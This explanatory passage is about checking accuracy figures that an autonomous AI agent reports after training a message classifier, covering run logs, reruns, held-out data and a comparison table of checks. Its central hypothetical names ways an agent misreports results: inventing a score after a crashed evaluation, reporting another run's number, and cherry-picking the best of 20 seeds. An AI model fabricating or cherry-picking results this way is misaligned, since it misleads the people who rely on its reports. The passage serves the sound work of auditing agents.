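Half of the projects in this test had a leak. If only one in ten did, the auditor would correctly flag 8.3 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 19.8, so about seven in ten flags would be false. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect the code, but not proof of a leak.

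The log must also be complete. If the harness makes an entry whenever a training run starts, and the agent can't delete entries, failed and abandoned runs remain visible. Recording runs this way takes little effort, but someone still has to read the log. The log can't show whether the test was fair, because a trace can accurately record a biased benchmark, as *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) points out.

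### Running the experiment again

An independent person or program can rerun the agent's code in a clean environment and compare the new result with the reported one. A rerun with the same seed tests whether the code produces the reported result, and reruns with new seeds test whether that result is typical. Each rerun takes about as long as the original, which may be minutes for a small classifier or weeks for a large model.

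Neither kind of repetition will expose a leaked test set if it uses the same data. Detecting the leak requires test data that has always been kept where the agent can't read it. The company could have staff label another 1,000 messages, remove any that also occur in the training data, and score the finished classifier on the rest. It should withhold this score from the agent until the work is finished, so that the agent can't use it to choose among versions.

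The precision of such a test depends on its size. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent messages is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With an accuracy of 89% on 1,000 messages, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the test can easily expose a leak that adds ten points but would often miss one that adds a single point.

### Four ways to get 91.2%

Suppose the agent reports that its new classifier reached 91.2% accuracy on the original 1,000 test messages. Four different faults could be behind this figure.

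- **Invented figure:** the evaluation crashed, and the agent made up a plausible number.
- **Another run:** an experimental version scored 91.2%, but the classifier that the agent delivered scored 88.4%.
- **Leaked test set:** 200 of the test messages are copies of training messages. The classifier gets all 200 right, and 712 of the other 800, so its accuracy on new messages is 89%.
- **Best of 20:** the agent trained the classifier with 20 seeds and reported the best score. The average was 89.7% and the standard deviation 0.8 points, so the best would typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

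The table shows what each check should find if the records are complete. The entries are based on how the checks work, because no study has tested all of the checks on the same case.

| Check | Invented figure | Another run | Leaked test set | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its answer | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Compare the report with the transcript | Usually | Usually | Only if the report denies any overlap | Only if the report claims a single run |
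| Require a finished run and its files | Only if the program compares the number | Only if the program also identifies the delivered model | No | No |
| Read the complete log of runs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search the data for copies | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeat with the same seed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat with new seeds | If the error is large enough | If the error is large enough | No | Shows the typical score |
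| Score on unseen messages | If the error is large enough | If the error is large enough | If the leak is large enough | Partly |

The simplest checks are enough in all four cases. If the agent invented the 91.2% figure, it won't appear in the log, and if the agent took it from another run, it will appear there next to the wrong model. The log also lists the 20 training runs. A search for identical messages finds the 200 copies, and scoring them separately gives 100% for the copies and 89% for the other messages.

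The checks that need new data or more runs can be less conclusive. In the leak case, testing on 1,000 unseen messages would give a score of about 89%, but both that score and the original 91.2% are uncertain, so the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance. In the best-of-20 case, repeating the winning run with its original seed would give 91.2% again, or very nearly. Five new seeds would average about 89.7%, a fairer figure to report. They wouldn't prove that the agent had selected its best run, because a single run, with no selection, would score at least 1.5 points above the average about 3% of the time.

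A correct answer to the wrong question could also pass all these checks. The average of 2.6 days in the KDnuggets test came from valid code and real data, and repeating the calculation would give the same result. The article's advice for this kind of error is to read the question and then the names of the columns used in the calculation. For the classifier, someone would have to ask whether accuracy is the right measure. If only 8.8% of the messages are urgent, a program that marks every message as "not urgent" also scores 91.2%.
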